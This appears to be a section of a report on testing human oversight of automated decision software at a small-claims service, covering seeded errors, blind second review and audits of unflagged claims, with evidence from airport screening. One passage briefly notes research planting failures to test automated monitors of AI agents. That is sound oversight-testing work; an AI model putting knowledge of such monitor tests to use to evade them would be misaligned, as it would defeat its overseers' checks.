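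The service should automate acceptance in clear cases and leave rejection to an officer, because even a highly accurate program can make mistakes that the people affected can't detect. A program that was right about eligibility 98 per cent of the time might still turn away nearly everyone who described a dismissal in unusual words, and few of them would appeal.

Some decisions are better made without automation. If two neighbours disagree about what one of them said, a program that reads their statements is no better able than an officer to establish the truth, and the officer can also question them. Claims that raise novel law are unsuitable because the service would struggle to measure a program's accuracy on them. With only 100 such claims a year, a program that was right 95 per cent of the time would make about five mistakes and one that was right 90 per cent of the time about ten, so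 the service might well be unable to tell from a single year's results which it had bought. Software also helps little when checking its answer takes as long as deciding the claim.

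## How to test whether human oversight works

A service can give its officers the power, time and evidence to decide and still find that they approve whatever the software drafts. Counting how often they change a draft won't settle the matter, because that also depends on how often the drafts are wrong. Three tests give better evidence:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
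| Seeded errors: known mistakes placed among real cases | Reviewers who accept mistakes put in front of them | Cases nobody opens, and kinds of mistake nobody thought to plant |
| Blind second review: another person decides the same case without seeing the first decision or the software's output | Real mistakes, and how far the software sways reviewers | Mistakes that both people make |
| Random audit of unflagged cases | Urgent cases that the triage system missed | Poor review of the cases it flagged |

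A manager could check whether an officer knows which mode is active by asking her at random moments what will happen to the claim on her screen if she does nothing, and comparing her answer with the software's settings. None of the tests above would show that she is wrong about the mode.

### Planting known mistakes

At the small-claims service, a test with seeded errors could have five steps:

1. A senior officer copies some closed claims, changes the names and puts one mistake in each draft ruling.
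2. She writes down what will count as catching each mistake.
3. She mixes these drafts into the officers' ordinary work, along with similar drafts that contain no mistake.
4. The officers decide them as usual, while the software blocks anything they try to send.
5. She counts the mistakes they caught and the sound drafts they wrongly changed.

Suppose the officers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors, or 80 per cent. Another 60 might have given a different result, so the service also needs a range. A standard formula for the 95 per cent interval is

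(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. The interval here runs from about 68 to 88 per cent. Halving its width would take about four times as many seeded errors.

The sound drafts are necessary because an officer who objected to everything would catch all 60 mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, includes a clean copy of each paper for the same reason. It spreads 12 errors, from subtle to blatant, across three other copies, so that each has about as few errors as a real paper might. An office should also plant few mistakes in its queue, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones, and too many mistakes would make officers look more vigilant than they normally are.

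It is easy to plant mistakes that are too obvious. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers put 100 errors into papers and found that AI models caught their early, basic attempts at once. To make harder ones, they had to delete text, such as a sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, also suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. The service should therefore plant drafts that ignore a tenant's photograph as well as drafts with a wrong date.

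To test the triage system at the same time, the service could submit invented urgent claims at intake and count how many get help. Based on the earlier figures, about 72 in 100 would.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose an end-to-end test like this for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has already planted failures to test the automated monitors that watch such agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. They report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Evidence about human reviewers therefore has to come from older uses of the method.

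### False threats in real luggage

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the FAA's plans to show American screeners fictional weapons at random. In a typical system today, a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener presses a button and immediately tells them if the threat was fake. The screener must then examine the bag again without the fake item.

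*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million tests of how well screeners find fake threats, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

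This is good evidence that seeded errors can measure real vigilance, but the scores overstated how well screeners performed. They found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the fake threats, which may have been easier to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images of this kind and found that 34 per cent looked unrealistic in some way. For example, a gun might pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would not put it.

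Screeners may also come to recognise the images. Their average score rose over the four years, and the airport replaced as few as a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from familiarity and how much from skill. Everyone in their study worked with fake threats, so the study also doesn't show whether these tests make screeners more vigilant, which is one reason airports use them.

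A score for one person needs far more tests than a score for a team. Buser and colleagues define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They cite a recommended minimum of 0.8 if a low score has consequences for someone. Reaching 0.8 took 214 fake threats per screener in an average half-year, and reaching 0.7 took 125. They found that a standard formula predicts reliability well for other numbers of tests:

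r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of one test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. If the small-claims service divides its 60 seeded errors among five officers, each gets 12, so k is 12/125. If officers vary as much as screeners do, the reliability of their scores is about 0.18, so more than four-fifths of the variance in their scores is due to chance.

### Deciding the same case twice

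For a blind second review, a manager picks 200 decided claims at random and removes the first officer's decision, the software's recommendation and any summary the software wrote. A second officer then decides each claim from the parties' papers. If the two officers differ, a third person works out the right answer without knowing who decided what. The third person should also check some claims the officers agreed on.

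Disagreement alone proves little, because two conscientious officers who are each right about 80 per cent of the time will disagree on about 32 per cent of yes-or-no claims if their mistakes are independent. When they both get a claim wrong, their shared answer will look correct unless somebody checks it.

It is more informative to compare how often each officer agrees with the software. Suppose first officers see its recommendation before deciding and agree with it 95 per cent of the time, while second officers, who don't see it, agree 74 per cent of the time. Then, by the earlier formula for the agreement rate, the first officers gave way in

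(0.95 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 81 per cent

of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. With 200 claims, chance variation in the 74 per cent figure means the true share could easily be anywhere from 75 to 84 per cent. Giving way is sometimes sensible, so the service still needs the third person's answers to find out how many mistakes it caused.

In a small medical study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors wrote notes from the same 50 AI drafts. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors removed this error, but the least experienced left it in. A second review by any of the others would probably have caught it.

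The drafts also left out six details. The doctors who wrote notes on those patients by hand left out the same detail 58 per cent of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the details weren't very important. That is plausible, but the result also shows that a second person can easily miss what the software left out.

### Opening claims the software did not flag

An officer auditing unflagged claims should select them with a random-number generator, since she might otherwise pick the ones that looked interesting. She should read the originals within a day or two of their arrival, so that anyone the software missed can still get help.

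Small samples often find nothing. If 50 of the 9,075 unflagged claims are urgent, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is about

(1 − 50/9,075)³⁰⁰ = 19 per cent

If the auditor recognises only 80 per cent of the urgent claims she opens, she has more than a one in four chance of finding none. As a rule of thumb, when she finds none in a sample of n claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 1 per cent, or roughly 90 urgent claims.

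The service can do better with the same 300 checks by concentrating on claims that nearly got a flag. The lower threshold considered earlier would have flagged 980 more claims, 30 of them urgent. Suppose the auditor opens 100 of these and 200 of the other 8,095, and finds three urgent claims in the first group and one in the second:

| Unflagged claims | Total | Opened | Urgent ones found | Claims each one stands for | Estimated urgent claims |
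|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 980 | 100 | 3 | 9.8 | 29.4 |
| The rest | 8,095 | 200 | 1 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| All | 9,075 | 300 | 4 | – | 69.9 |

The chance of finding no urgent claims falls from 19 per cent to about 2 per cent. But the result needs reweighting, because the auditor deliberately looked where urgent claims were more common. Applying the raw rate of four in 300 to the whole pile would give an estimate of 121 missed claims. Multiplying each urgent claim found by the number of claims it represents gives 70. The true number is 50, which the weighted estimate would average over many audits. Riz à Porta and colleagues made a similar correction, because images that screeners had missed made up a quarter of their sample but only about a tenth of the images in use.

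A single audit is still imprecise. If the auditor had found nothing in the second group, the estimate would have been 29 instead of 70. The standard error, a measure of how far such estimates typically differ from the true number, is about 32 claims, compared with 38 for a simple random sample. If she opened 200 claims near the threshold and only 100 of the rest, she would almost certainly find something, but the standard error would rise to about 41. The best division depends on whether the service mainly wants examples to learn from or an estimate of how many people it is missing.

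Rejections also deserve extra checks, because nobody looks again at a suitable candidate who is rejected, whereas someone will probably notice an unsuitable one who gets through. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes recruitment in which a manager weighs up the successful candidates but rejects others with a click because of a low automated score (ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*). At the small-claims service, the software proposes to reject 800 of the 10,000 claims a year as ineligible, so a random sample of 300 claims would include about 24 of these proposals. If 40 of the 800 were wrong, those 24 would include none of the mistakes about 29 per cent of the time, whereas a sample of 100 proposed rejections would almost always include at least one.

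The auditor should also record how long each mistake went unnoticed, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends for defects in AI-generated research work. Finding an urgent claim after its time limit has passed still helps to measure the software, but it is too late to help the claimant.

### Keeping tests harmless and fair

No test case may affect a real party. The service should never plant a mistake in a live ruling, because the officer might miss it. Copies of closed claims are safer if the software can't send letters, payments or rulings from them. The copies must also stay out of the service's statistics and the software's training data. A test with 60 drafts that contain mistakes and 60 that don't, at 15 minutes each, would take officers 30 hours. Unless the service adds those hours to their schedules, real claimants will wait longer.

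Officers should know that tests take place and why, but not which cases are tests. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends sharing the results with the whole team anonymously. This is kinder to officers, and it avoids judging them individually on too few tests to give a reliable score. If the service required each officer to catch at least nine of her 12 seeded errors, an officer who catches 80 per cent of mistakes on average would fail about one time in five. Among five such officers, there would be a two-in-three chance that at least one failed.

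Officers will also learn to spot test cases if they can. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate everyday performance. The service should retire each test case after one use. It could also ask officers at the end of the month which cases they had suspected, and trust the score less if they guessed better than chance.

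Before blaming an officer for missing a mistake, a manager should check that she could have done something about it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Those whose software gave them only one possible action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two or more. Their feelings don't settle who was responsible, but feeling less responsible was reasonable when they had no alternative. Officers also need to know that disagreeing with the software won't count against them, as the ICO advises in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*

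### What to do after a failed test

The service should set its pass mark before the test, or a manager will be tempted to call any result acceptable. If the mark is 90 per cent, catching 48 of 60 seeded errors is a failure, because the top of the confidence interval is below 90. If the mark is 85 per cent, the result is inconclusive and the service should run more tests.

Airports usually retrain screeners who score too low. EU rules require this extra training, and screeners must also pass a test before they return to work. Retraining is cheaper than most alternatives, but training didn't reduce omission errors among the students in Skitka's study, and it can't give an officer more time.

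If officers catch more seeded errors when they have more time, the remedy is to give each officer fewer cases. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more fake threats after ten minutes. The EU limits continuous screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. Cutting each officer's load from eight claims a day to six would mean ten fewer decisions a day, so the service would need almost two more officers to keep up.

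If the missed mistakes are mostly of one kind, it makes more sense to narrow the software's task. For example, if officers keep accepting drafts that ignore photographs, the software could stop drafting rulings on claims that include them.

Some failures justify suspending the automated route. The ICO recommends this, if necessary, when an organisation finds grave or frequent mistakes. In the triage system, someone would then read every claim until the service had fixed the fault. At £5 a check, reading a month's unflagged claims would cost about £3,800, which is a small sum if people are losing their cases because time limits expire. One serious mistake may be reason enough, even if the sample is too small to give a precise error rate, particularly if the same fault could affect other claims.

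The service should then look for earlier claimants affected by the fault and contact them, since some may still have time to act. It should repeat the test with new cases before it restores the automated route.
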